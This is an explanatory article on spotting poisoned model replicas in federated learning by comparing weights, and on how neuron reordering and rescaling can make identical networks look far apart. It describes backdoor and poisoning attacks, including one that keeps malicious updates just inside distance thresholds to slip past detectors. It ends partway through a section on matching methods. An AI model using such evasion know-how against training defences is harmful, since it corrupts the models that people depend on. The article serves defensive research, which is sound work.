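# Detecting poisoned models by weight distance when neurons can be reordered

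## Why would anyone look for a poisoned model by comparing weights?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many owners keep to themselves. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and returns the result to a central server, which merges the copies. Google introduced the method in 2016 and has used it on Android phones for next-word prediction, emoji suggestion and smart replies. Apple has its own version for Siri and its keyboard, and other groups have built systems that train on the medical records of several hospitals or the financial data of several banks, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026).

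A participant in this arrangement can return a deliberately spoiled copy, and the server, which never handles the training data, has little besides the copy itself to judge it by. One family of checks therefore compares the weights of the returned copies and treats a copy that lies far from the others as suspect. This comparison can mislead because two copies can do exactly the same thing with very different weights.

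### One round of federated averaging

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, called neurons. What it computes depends on its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts (the word here includes the constant terms, or biases, that each neuron adds). The standard federated procedure, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. It runs in rounds, and a round goes like this:

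1. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends each of them the current weights $w_t$ of the shared model, the global model.
2. Each chosen participant $k$ splits its private data into small batches and makes several passes over them. For each batch $b$ it changes the weights by $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error, $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
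3. The participant returns its trained weights $w_k$. This trained copy is its replica.
4. The server forms the next global model as a weighted average, $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of training examples that participant $k$ holds and $n$ is the total across the participants in the average.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) estimates that training on phones takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in a typical round. Federations of companies or hospitals are much smaller, usually 2 to 100 participants, so one bad member matters more.

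Plain averaging offers no protection. *GuardFed* (2025) cites the standard result that no linear combination of what participants return can tolerate even one Byzantine participant, meaning one that may return anything. Suppose the attacker's share of the average is $a$ and the honest replicas together contribute $h$. If the attacker returns $(v - h)/a$, the next global model is $v$, for any $v$ the attacker chooses. In practice the attacker has to estimate $h$. With ten equal participants, $a$ is one tenth, so the attacker must exaggerate the change it wants about tenfold. Such a replica would be conspicuous, which suggests that comparing weights could be useful.

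### What the server has to work with

Many of the usual ways to catch tampering start with the training data. An engineer can search it for odd examples or wrong labels and remove them. In federated learning, the data never leave the participants, and Avent and colleagues point out that methods for cleaning data or removing suspicious neurons from a network generally need that data or something similar.

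Sometimes the server does not get the individual replicas either, because weights can leak what they were trained on. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple word-count model, where the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words a user typed. *Secure aggregation* addresses this with a cryptographic protocol in which participants mask what they send so that the server can recover only the sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) proposed it for federated learning because the server needs only the sum to compute an average. However, the server then cannot run a test that compares one participant with another, because it has only the total.

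There are ways round this, at a price:

- *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) splits the work between two servers and discloses only the distances between participants' gradients. That suits a plain distance test, but a server that holds only distances cannot rearrange a network's neurons before measuring, since that takes the weights themselves.
- Sealed hardware, in which a program runs on data that the machine's operator cannot read, is another option. *Voltran* (2024) describes an earlier system, SEAR, that used Intel's version of it to run attack-resistant averaging while keeping the replicas private.
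- *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) gives up on replicas altogether. Participants report how well the merged model does on their own data, and the server uses those reports to decide whom to trust.

The tests below need individual replicas, so they apply only where the server, or a sealed program acting for it, has them.

### What poisoning is, and where it happens

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines poisoning as an attack on a model during its training. An availability attack makes the model worse overall, which usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally except on inputs that carry a chosen trigger. BadNets, the first such attack, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. Avent and colleagues describe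 a version in which a small visual mark makes a model label green cars as birds.

A server with its own clean test data could measure each replica's accuracy, and some defences do this. However, high accuracy is weak evidence that a replica has no backdoor, because the test data will not contain the trigger unless someone already knows what it is.

A participant can tamper with the data, the training procedure or the trained weights. The simplest way to alter the data is label flipping, which attaches wrong labels to correct examples. One attack on the training procedure, surveyed in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), trains the replica on the assigned task and a hostile task together. A participant can also train honestly and then edit the weights before returning them. The same survey lists attacks that reverse the gradient, replace it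 with random values, or set a fixed share of its entries to zero.

Whether an attacker alters the training data or the updates, the server receives a replica with different weights from those it would otherwise have had. Avent and colleagues conclude that any defence against altered updates can also be used against altered data. I think this generality is the best argument for comparing weights. The test requires no training data, no guess about the trigger, and no knowledge of the attacker's method.

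### Measuring how far apart two models lie

To compare two replicas, the server writes each one as a single vector, with the layers and the weights within each layer in a fixed order. One of the networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 200 neurons each, so its vector has 199,210 numbers. Each position has a fixed meaning, such as "the weight from the first pixel to the first neuron".

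For two such vectors $a$ and $b$ with $d$ entries, the Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance in $d$ dimensions:

$$d_E(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them:

$$d_C(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

where $\lVert a \rVert$ is the length of $a$, its Euclidean distance from zero. Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. The two measures catch different things. If an attacker multiplies an honest vector by ten, the Euclidean distance from the original is nine times the original's length and the cosine distance is zero. If the attacker flips every sign, cosine distance takes its largest possible value.

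Which vectors go into the formula also matters. The server can compare whole replicas or updates, where an update is the replica minus the global model it started from, $\Delta_k = w_k - w_t$. When all participants have a shared start, meaning the same initial weights, the Euclidean distance is the same either way because $w_t$ cancels, giving $w_i - w_j = \Delta_i - \Delta_j$.

With cosine distance, the choice between comparing updates and comparing whole replicas can decide the result. Suppose a global model's weight vector has length 100, and two participants each move it by a distance of 1, in opposite directions and at right angles to the vector. The cosine distance between their updates is 2, but between their whole replicas it is about 0.0002, because the global vector they share is 100 times as long as either update.

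The starting weights don't cancel if participants $i$ and $j$ begin from different weights $s_i$ and $s_j$. In that case $w_i - w_j = (s_i - s_j) + (\Delta_i - \Delta_j)$, so the distance between the two models includes a gap that existed before training. If the server knows the starting weights, it can remove this gap by subtracting each participant's own start, but the resulting updates are then changes from different starting points.

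### The assumption behind the test

Detectors of this kind typically join all of a participant's weight changes into one vector and look for outliers, as *FedMID* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes. The approach is still in use. *FedSurrogate* (2026), a defence against backdoors, uses a matrix of distances between participants, computed on the layers it identifies as critical.

The reasoning requires that most replicas are honest, that honest replicas lie close together, and that a poisoned replica lies apart from them. Most replicas must be honest because distance measures only how much replicas differ, not which ones are poisoned. If attackers outnumber everyone else and return similar replicas, the honest ones are the outliers. Han and colleagues explicitly assume that malicious participants do not outnumber benign ones.

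Crude attacks tend to land far from benign updates. Li and colleagues note that this is unavoidable for reversed or randomised gradients, which a defence can then discard. A more careful attacker keeps the poisoned update close enough to pass the distance test, so a small distance does not show that a replica is benign. In the *Little is Enough* attack, the attacker trains normally on the data of the participants it controls, computes the mean and standard deviation of the resulting gradients, and returns the mean shifted by a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. NIST warns that motivated attackers can build such limits into their attacks and bypass most defences that exclude suspicious updates.

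A large distance does not prove that a model is poisoned either. The comparison requires honest replicas to lie close together, but an honest replica can end up far from the others for several ordinary reasons.

A model whose weights are far from the others may have had a different initialisation. Networks start from random weights, so two participants who draw them separately start far apart. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-reading networks, each network on its own 600 examples, and then averaged the two sets of weights. The average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network when the pair started from the same weights, but it performed badly when they started from different ones. This is only indirect evidence that the separately started networks were far apart, because the experiment measured loss rather than distance, but the result would be hard to explain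 if their weights had been nearly the same. Federated averaging avoids the problem by sending everyone the same weights at the start of each round. The problem returns when participants train from scratch and submit finished models.

A replica may lie far from the others because it was trained on different data. One person's phone does not hold a representative sample of everyone's typing, and training on data whose distribution differs between participants (non-IID data) moves the replicas' weights in different directions. Avent and colleagues worry that a defence that discards whatever lies far from the median may be unfair to users with unusual but legitimate data. They also list accidents, such as a low-resolution camera or a preprocessing bug that inverts the pixels of every image. A replica trained on inverted images may well be worth excluding, even though it is not the result of an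 attack.

An honest model may be far from the others because it trained for longer. Under federated averaging, participants with more data take more training steps. With batches of 50 and 20 passes over the data, 600 examples take 240 steps and 6,000 take 2,400. Models can also drift apart when they train for the same number of steps. Han and colleagues gave five simulated participants the same image dataset and initial weights, so that only the random order of the training examples differed. The distances between their updates grew during training, while a comparison based on the networks' internal responses to test images changed little and sometimes fell. In a second run, two of ten participants flipped labels. With further training, the distance among honest participants grew relative to the distance between honest and malicious ones, so a detector had less contrast to rely on.

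Finally, the model may have its neurons in a different order. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes, but it does reorder the entries of the weight vector. Han and colleagues give this as a reason a detector might mistake an honest participant for a malicious one. Their drift experiment does not isolate this effect, though, because weights can drift apart from a shared start without any neurons being reordered.

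A raw distance combines the effects of all these causes and any tampering into one number. Which of these causes can the server distinguish from an attack by using a distance, and what would it have to do to the weights first?

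## How can identical networks have distant weights?

Among the harmless causes of a large weight distance, only reordering neurons has no effect on what the network does. Yet reordering can put a harmless copy farther from the original than a poisoned one.

### Reordering a hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons. For an input $x$ it computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b) + c$$

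Row $i$ of $W_1$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$, column $i$ of $W_2$ holds its outgoing weights, and $b_i$ is its bias. The output biases are $c$. The activation function $\sigma$ applies the same rule to each neuron's total separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by $P$ reorders its entries, and multiplying by the transpose $P^\top$ puts them back, so $P^\top P = I$. To list the neurons in a new order, replace $W_1$ with $PW_1$, $b$ with $Pb$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^\top$. The output stays the same for the following reasons:

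1. The neurons' totals become $PW_1x + Pb = P(W_1x + b)$, which are the old totals in a new order.
2. Since $\sigma$ treats every entry alike, $\sigma(Pz) = P\sigma(z)$ for any vector $z$.
3. The next layer then computes $W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x+b) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b)$, exactly as before.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such transformations, credits the result to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

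It extends to deeper networks, as Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, set out. Each layer $\ell$ gets its own permutation $P_\ell$, and the new weights are

$$W'_\ell = P_\ell W_\ell P_{\ell-1}^\top, \qquad b'_\ell = P_\ell b_\ell$$

The rows of a weight matrix follow the order of the neurons in its own layer, and the columns follow the order of the previous layer. The input and the final output keep their order ($P_0 = P_L = I$ for a network of $L$ layers), because the first input must still be the first pixel.

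A layer of $h$ neurons has $h! = h \times (h-1) \times \dots \times 1$ possible orders, and the counts for separate layers multiply. The digit-reading network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons has $(200!)^2$ possible orders, or about $6 \times 10^{749}$. Each gives a different weight vector, provided no two neurons in a layer have identical weights. A server can't try them all, so algorithms that undo a permutation have to find it without an exhaustive search.

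### A harmless swap and a harmful edit

Two neurons are enough to make the raw distance misleading. Suppose a ReLU network has two inputs, no biases, incoming weights $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and outgoing weights 1 and 2. It computes

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

One participant returns this network with its neurons swapped. Another keeps the original order but lowers the second outgoing weight from 2 to 1.

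| Network | Weight vector | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Neurons swapped | (0, 1, 3, 0, 2, 1) | √22 ≈ 4.69 | 0.73 | 5 |
| One weight lowered | (3, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.03 | 4 |

Both distances rank the harmless swapped network as more abnormal than the edited one. Changing the threshold does not help, because any threshold that accepts the swapped network also accepts the edited one.

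### How far a reordering can move the weights

Let $w$ be the vector of weights that a reordering can move (the output biases, for example, never move) and let $\Pi w$ be the same weights after the reordering. Both vectors contain the same numbers, so they have the same norm, and expanding the square gives

$$\lVert w - \Pi w \rVert^2 = 2\lVert w \rVert^2 - 2\,w \cdot \Pi w$$

The last term multiplies each weight by the weight that took its place. If the weights are independent with an average of zero, the products of different weights are as likely to be negative as positive, and in a large network they nearly cancel. The distance is therefore about $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert w \rVert$, or 1.41 times the norm.

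A random permutation leaves each neuron in its old position with probability $1/h$, so the expected squared distance for one hidden layer is $2\lVert w \rVert^2(1 - 1/h)$. With 200 neurons, the distance is about 1.411 times the norm, compared with 1.414 without this correction.

Trained weights need not average to zero, and the distance is smaller when the neurons resemble one another. Let $v_i$ be the vector of neuron $i$'s incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and let $\bar v$ be the average of these vectors. For one hidden layer with any weights, the expected squared distance over all orders is exactly $2\sum_i \lVert v_i - \bar v \rVert^2$. The two-neuron network has only non-negative weights, so swapping its neurons gives a distance of 4.69, rather than the 5.48 obtained by multiplying its norm of 3.87 by $\sqrt2$.

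Reordering only some of the neurons moves the weights less than reordering all of them. Swapping neurons $i$ and $j$ gives a distance of $\sqrt2\,\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert$. In a layer of 200 neurons with equal norms and unrelated weights, this is about 0.14 times the layer's norm. A harmless copy may therefore be anywhere from slightly to very far from the original, depending on how many neurons have moved.

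Reordering a network's neurons can move its weight vector $w$ by a distance of at most $2\lVert w \rVert$. This follows from the triangle inequality, since the distance between two vectors is at most the sum of their norms, and reordering doesn't change the norm. The distance reaches this limit only if the reordering replaces every weight with its negative, which requires the neurons to come in exactly opposite pairs.

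Reordering neurons can change a model's weights far more than a round of training does. The two replicas in the earlier example started from a global model of norm 100 and are 2 apart. If nearly all the weights belong to hidden neurons and average about zero, a randomly reordered copy of that global model is about 141 away from the original.

### Rescaling has no such limit

Reordering neurons preserves the norm of the weights, and this limits the distance between the original and reordered networks. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can change the norm while leaving the network's function the same. For any positive number $a$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(az) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by $a$ multiplies its activation by $a$. Dividing its outgoing weights by $a$ cancels this change.

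In the two-neuron network, scaling the first neuron by 10 changes its incoming weights from $(3,0)$ to $(30,0)$ and its outgoing weight from 1 to 0.1. The network still computes the same function, but the distance between the old and new weights is $\sqrt{27^2 + 0.9^2}$, or about 27. With a factor of 1,000, the distance is about 2,997. Scaling by 10 also raises the norm of the weight vector from 3.9 to 30.1, so a test that checks only the norm would flag the change too. Putting the neurons back in order doesn't remove these differences in scale, so a server has to remove them separately.

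Zhao and colleagues list similar freedoms for other components. The limits in the last column follow from the formulas.

| Component | Change that leaves the output the same | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or leaky ReLU neuron | Multiply incoming weights and bias by a positive number, divide outgoing weights by it | None |
| Tanh neuron | Flip the sign of incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights | Twice the norm of the neuron's weights |
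| Batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's total across a batch of inputs | Multiply the incoming weights by a positive number, with no compensation elsewhere | None |
| Softmax output, which turns class scores into probabilities | Add the same vector to every class's weights | None |

### Residual connections and attention heads

Modern architectures restrict some of these freedoms and add others. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. If only the output is reordered, the sum combines the wrong entries. *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) gives the example of a convolutional network (a common type of image classifier, in which channels play the role of neurons) with a residual connection between two convolutions. The channels between those convolutions cannot be permuted on their own. Every layer that adds to the same running total must use the same order.

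In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, each token, or piece of text, has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, show that the coordinates of this stream can be changed in many more ways than reordering without changing the network's output. Before a layer reads the stream, a normalisation step divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. Once the step's learned gains have been moved into the next weight matrix, one can rotate the whole stream by any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths) and multiply it by any positive number. The matrices that write to the stream apply the rotation and scaling, those that read from it undo the rotation, and the normalisation step removes the scaling.

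Rotation alone keeps every matrix's norm, so the distance between the two sets of weights is still at most twice the norm, but scaling removes this limit. Each transformer layer also contains a feed-forward block, an ordinary hidden layer whose neurons can be reordered as before.

The other part of a transformer layer is attention, which mixes information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query and a key for every token, uses their dot products to set how much each token draws on the others, and mixes the tokens' value vectors in those proportions. With one row of $X$ per token and heads of width $d$, head $i$ contributes

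$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}W_{K,i}^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) X W_{V,i} W_{O,i}$$

The layer adds up these contributions, so the order of the heads makes no difference. Within a head, only the products $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$ affect the result. Replacing $W_Q$ with $W_QM$ and $W_K$ with $W_KM^{-\top}$ leaves the first product unchanged for any invertible matrix $M$. The same works for $W_V$ and $W_O$ with a second invertible matrix. Both replacements are changes of basis, so the head represents the same vectors in different coordinates. With $M = 10I$, the query weights grow tenfold and the key weights shrink tenfold. Larger factors move the weights further, so the distance has no upper limit here either.

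*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts 663,552 permutations that preserve the function of an attention layer with just two heads of width four. Continuous changes of basis add to these. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, find more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a standard transformer with 110 million parameters. Twelve layers of twelve heads, each of width 64, would give $12 \times 12 \times 2 \times 64^2 = 1{,}179{,}648$. In their tests on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, transformations from their list preserved the outputs to machine precision, while transformations not on the list produced large errors.

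Rotary position encoding, which many recent language models use, removes much of the freedom between queries and keys. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. This puts a rotation matrix $R$ between the two weight matrices, giving $W_QRW_K^\top$. The change of basis now cancels only if it commutes with $R$ for every relative position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, apart from special cases, the only remaining freedom is to rotate and scale each pair separately. For a head of width 128, that leaves 128 free numbers instead of $128^2 = 16{,}384$. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the freedom between values and outputs. The older sinusoidal encoding leaves the query-key freedom intact too, because it only shifts the layer's input.

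The restriction assumes that every pair rotates at a different speed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that pairs with equal speeds can mix, which restores some freedom. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) explains that grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one key and value head, reduces the freedom further because the sharing heads have to change basis together. Even with these limits, rotary encoding permits multiplying the queries by any factor, such as 10, and dividing the keys by the same factor, so the weight distance between two identical models can still be arbitrarily large.

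It is less clear whether anyone has a full list of symmetries for whole transformers. Tran and colleagues' result concerns a single attention layer. Wang and Wang claim a complete description of the full model, but their description is a product of separate groups for each layer, which omits the rotation of the residual stream that Li and Shen apply to all layers at once. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) describes the question as open for deep networks with non-linear attention. Even if a server removed every known symmetry, the remaining distance might not reflect a difference in function.

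### Low-rank adapters

Participants who fine-tune a large language model together often don't exchange the whole model. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they keep an existing weight matrix $W$ fixed and train two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses $W + BA$. If $W$ is $n \times m$, then $B$ is $n \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times m$, with $r$ much smaller than $n$ or $m$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 8$, a participant sends 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

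Everyone shares the same $W$, which fixes the order of the neurons. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, point out that adapters therefore generally lack the permutation symmetry of ordinary layers. They have a different one. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $R$,

$$(BR)(R^{-1}A) = BA$$

so the factors can change while the correction stays the same. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FedRot-LoRA*, illustrate this with single numbers. One participant has $B = 2$ and $A = 0.5$, and another has $B = 1.5$ and $A = 2/3$. Both products are 1, although the pairs are 0.53 apart. If a third participant returns $B = 2$ and $A = 0.6$, its pair is only 0.1 from the first, but its product is 1.2. As with the swapped neurons, the harmless copy is farther away than the one that behaves differently.

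The same ambiguity damages plain averaging. If one participant holds $(2, 0.5)$ and another holds $(-2, -0.5)$, their products are again the same, but their factors average to zero. Zhang and colleagues have each participant rotate its factors towards the previous global adapter before sending them. This gave better models than existing federated methods in their tests on RoBERTa-Large and Llama 3-8B, which is indirect evidence that honest factors drift apart in this way even though all participants start each round from the same adapter. A server can avoid the problem when comparing adapters by measuring the distance between the products $BA$.

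### Permuting real models

Reordering neurons leaves a network's output unchanged in exact algebra, but on a computer the output can change slightly because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. Gilkarov and Dubin measured this effect on trained models. They aimed to destroy malware hidden in a model's weights, since a program that reads its payload from fixed positions fails once the neurons have moved. They randomly permuted four image classifiers and one language model, ten times each. The classifiers' scores below are accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Llama's score is F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answers, on the SQuAD reading test.

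| Model | Share of parameters changed | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 76% | 74.434 | 74.434 |
| ResNet50 | 80% | 80.844 | 80.844 |
| ResNet101 | 88% | 81.904 | 81.904 |
| VGG11 | 100% | 69.046 | 69.044 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 60% | 18.09 | 18.01 ± 0.2 |

The change in VGG11 amounts to one image in 50,000. Llama's average moved by less than the variation between runs, and Gilkarov and Dubin attribute the difference to floating-point arithmetic. Some shares are below 100% because Gilkarov and Dubin permuted only certain layers. In the networks with residual connections, for instance, they reordered only the channels inside each block.

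They also added random noise to the weights for comparison. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.8% to 48.8%. They did not report weight distances, but we can estimate them roughly. Across 25 million parameters, that noise moves the weight vector by about $0.001 \times \sqrt{25{,}000{,}000} = 5$. The permutation changed 20 million parameters, so by the $\sqrt2$ estimate it moved the vector by about 6,300 times the typical size of a permuted weight. This exceeds 5 if that size is larger than 0.0008. It very probably is, since a network would be unlikely to classify almost half the images correctly after noise as large as its weights. A raw distance test would then have ranked the permuted but intact ResNet50 as more suspicious than the one damaged by noise.

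## How are the neurons of two networks matched, and how much distance does that remove?

A server can remove the effect of neuron order by rearranging one network's neurons to line up with the other's before measuring the distance between them. This brings the distance to zero if one network is only a shuffled copy of the other, but most of the distance remains between unpoisoned networks that started from different random weights. In tests by Ito and colleagues, matching removed between 7% and 27% of it.

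### The distance that matching minimises

Take two networks $a$ and $b$ with $L$ weight matrices each. The server leaves $a$ alone and looks for the reordering of $b$ that brings it closest:

$$\min_{P_1,\dots,P_{L-1}} \; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert W_\ell^a - P_\ell W_\ell^b P_{\ell-1}^\top \rVert^2$$

As before, $P_\ell$ reorders the layer's outputs, $P_{\ell-1}$ reorders its inputs, and $P_0 = P_L = I$. Each weight matrix includes the biases as an extra column. The aligned distance is the square root of the minimum.

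Reordering does not change the norm of a matrix. When we expand the square, the only part that depends on the permutations is the sum of products of corresponding weights, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising

$$\sum_{\ell} \langle W_\ell^a,\; \widetilde W_\ell \rangle$$

where $\widetilde W_\ell$ is the reordered matrix of $b$ from the formula above, and $\langle A, B\rangle$ means "multiply the matrices entry by entry and add up the results".

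With one hidden layer, this total is a sum over pairs of neurons. The similarity of a pair is the dot product of their incoming weights, plus the product of their biases, plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. The two-neuron network from the previous section and its swapped copy give these similarities:

| | Copy's first neuron: in (0, 1), out 2 | Copy's second neuron: in (3, 0), out 1 |
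|---|---|---|
| Original's first neuron: in (3, 0), out 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Original's second neuron: in (0, 1), out 2 | 5 | 2 |

Pairing the neurons in the order listed gives a total inner product of $2 + 2 = 4$. Swapping them gives $10 + 5 = 15$, so swapping is the better match. Each network has a squared norm of 15, so the swap reduces the squared distance from $15 + 15 - 2 \times 4 = 22$ to $15 + 15 - 2 \times 15 = 0$.

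For the network with one weight lowered from 2 to 1, keeping the neurons in order gives a total similarity of 13 and swapping them gives 3, so the server keeps the order and the distance stays at 1. Matching corrects the original ranking, in which the harmless copy looked more abnormal than the edited network (distances of 4.69 and 1).

### Why several hidden layers are harder than one

Choosing the best set of pairs from a table like this is a linear assignment problem, the same task as assigning 200 workers to 200 jobs, one each, when every worker is better at some jobs than others. There are $200!$ possible matchings, but standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best one in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons.

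This stops working when there are two or more hidden layers. The middle term becomes $\langle W_2^a, P_2 W_2^b P_1^\top\rangle$, which contains two unknown permutations multiplied together, so the best order for each layer depends on the order chosen for the other. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) proved in *Git Re-Basin* that finding the best orders jointly is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They also proved that if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists assume, then no fast algorithm can guarantee a total similarity within a fixed factor of the best.

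In practice, a server gets an upper bound on the aligned distance. Reordering neurons doesn't change what either network computes, so any order the server finds gives a valid distance, but another order may give a smaller one.

### Weight matching, one layer at a time

Ainsworth and colleagues get round the difficulty by solving for one layer while holding the others fixed, which turns the problem back into linear assignment. Their weight-matching algorithm works as follows:

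1. Start with every layer of $b$ in its existing order.
2. Go through the hidden layers in a random order. For layer $\ell$, compute the table of similarities $$W_\ell^a P_{\ell-1}(W_\ell^b)^\top + (W_{\ell+1}^a)^\top P_{\ell+1} W_{\ell+1}^b$$ The first part compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights, using the current orders of the neighbouring layers.
3. Solve the assignment problem for this table and use the answer as the new $P_\ell$.
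4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass changes nothing.

No step can lower the total similarity, and the number of orders is finite, so the procedure ends. The final distance can't be larger than the raw distance. However, the procedure may stop at an order that reordering any single layer wouldn't improve, even though reordering two layers together would.

On one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, the method took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, 33 seconds for a ResNet50 and 194 seconds for a ResNet20 made 32 times as wide. In a handful of experiments, Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network's neurons at random, and the method recovered the exact permutation in three or four passes. This is the best evidence that a server can undo a pure reordering in practice, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

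Matching independently trained networks is less clear-cut, because there is no hidden permutation to recover and many neuron orders are about equally good. In *C²M³*, Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) ran the same algorithm repeatedly on the same pair of networks, processing the layers in a different random order each time, and then averaged the matched weights. The accuracy of the averaged network varied by up to 10%. A server that uses this method should therefore run it several times and keep the smallest distance. This is valid because every run gives an upper limit on the minimum distance over all neuron orders.

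Crisostomi and colleagues avoid the randomness by updating all layers together. They use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which temporarily allows fractional matches. At each step, it computes how the total similarity would change with each permutation, solves one assignment problem per layer, and moves part of the way towards those solutions. For two networks, their method produced the same matching every time, and the averaged models were about as accurate as those from Ainsworth and colleagues' method.

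Weight matching can also go wrong if someone has rescaled the neurons. For example, someone could take an unswapped copy of the two-neuron network, divide the first neuron's incoming weights by 100 and multiply its outgoing weight by 100. The neuron now has incoming weights $(0.03, 0)$ and outgoing weight 100, and the network computes the same function as before. The correct pairing has a total similarity of about 105, but the wrong one has 202, because the large outgoing weight dominates the dot products. The server would therefore swap two neurons that were already in the right place. To avoid this, it should put neurons on a common scale before matching them, not only before measuring the distance.

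Some architectures also restrict which neurons can be matched. Group normalisation standardises neurons in fixed groups, so its output depends on which neurons share a group. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore expect permutation methods to fail on networks that use it, though they did not test this. They did find that matching failed to join ConvNeXt networks, which have few permutation symmetries.

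### Matching by behaviour instead of weights

Activation matching pairs neurons that respond alike. The server runs the same $n$ inputs through both networks and records each layer's activations in a matrix $Z$, with one row per neuron and one column per input. It then solves

$$\min_{P} \lVert Z^a - P Z^b \rVert^2 \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad \max_P \,\langle P,\; Z^a (Z^b)^\top \rangle$$

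Each layer's table of similarities does not depend on the order of neurons in any other layer, so the server can find the exact best matching for every layer. However, this method needs suitable inputs, and it minimises the difference between activations, not the distance between weights.

*Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (Singh and Jaggi, 2020) matches the neurons in $b$ to those in $a$ so that the total dissimilarity between partners is as small as possible. A neuron can be split between partners, for example 60% to one and 40% to another. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, the version that compares weights makes one pass through the layers, starting at the input, and uses only each neuron's connections to the previous layer. When they used it to average two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, the result was 1.38% accurate. Their own weight matching, which also uses outgoing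 connections, gave 51.01%.

Split matches, which blend several neurons into one, are a problem for a detector because blending changes the function and shrinks the weights. Suppose two large layers have unrelated weights that average zero and have equal norm $\lVert w \rVert$. The distance between them is about $1.41\lVert w \rVert$. If the server matches every neuron in $b$ equally to every neuron in $a$, it replaces each one with the layer average, which is close to zero, and the distance falls to about $\lVert w \rVert$. The distance falls by 29% without any real match, so a distance test should only use one-to-one matches.

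But fractional matches are harmless as an intermediate step. Peña and colleagues (2023), in *Re-basin via Implicit Sinkhorn Differentiation*, use Sinkhorn's algorithm, which takes a table of positive numbers and alternately divides each row and each column by its sum until all the sums are 1. Small changes to the original numbers cause small changes in the result, so gradient descent can adjust the tables for every layer at once. At the end of the search, the method rounds each table to a true permutation. Ito and colleagues chose this version of weight matching for their main measurements because it optimises all layers together and might find better solutions.

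The last method, the straight-through estimator, looks for the order that makes the average of the two networks work well:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\theta_a + \pi(\theta_b)\big)\right)$$

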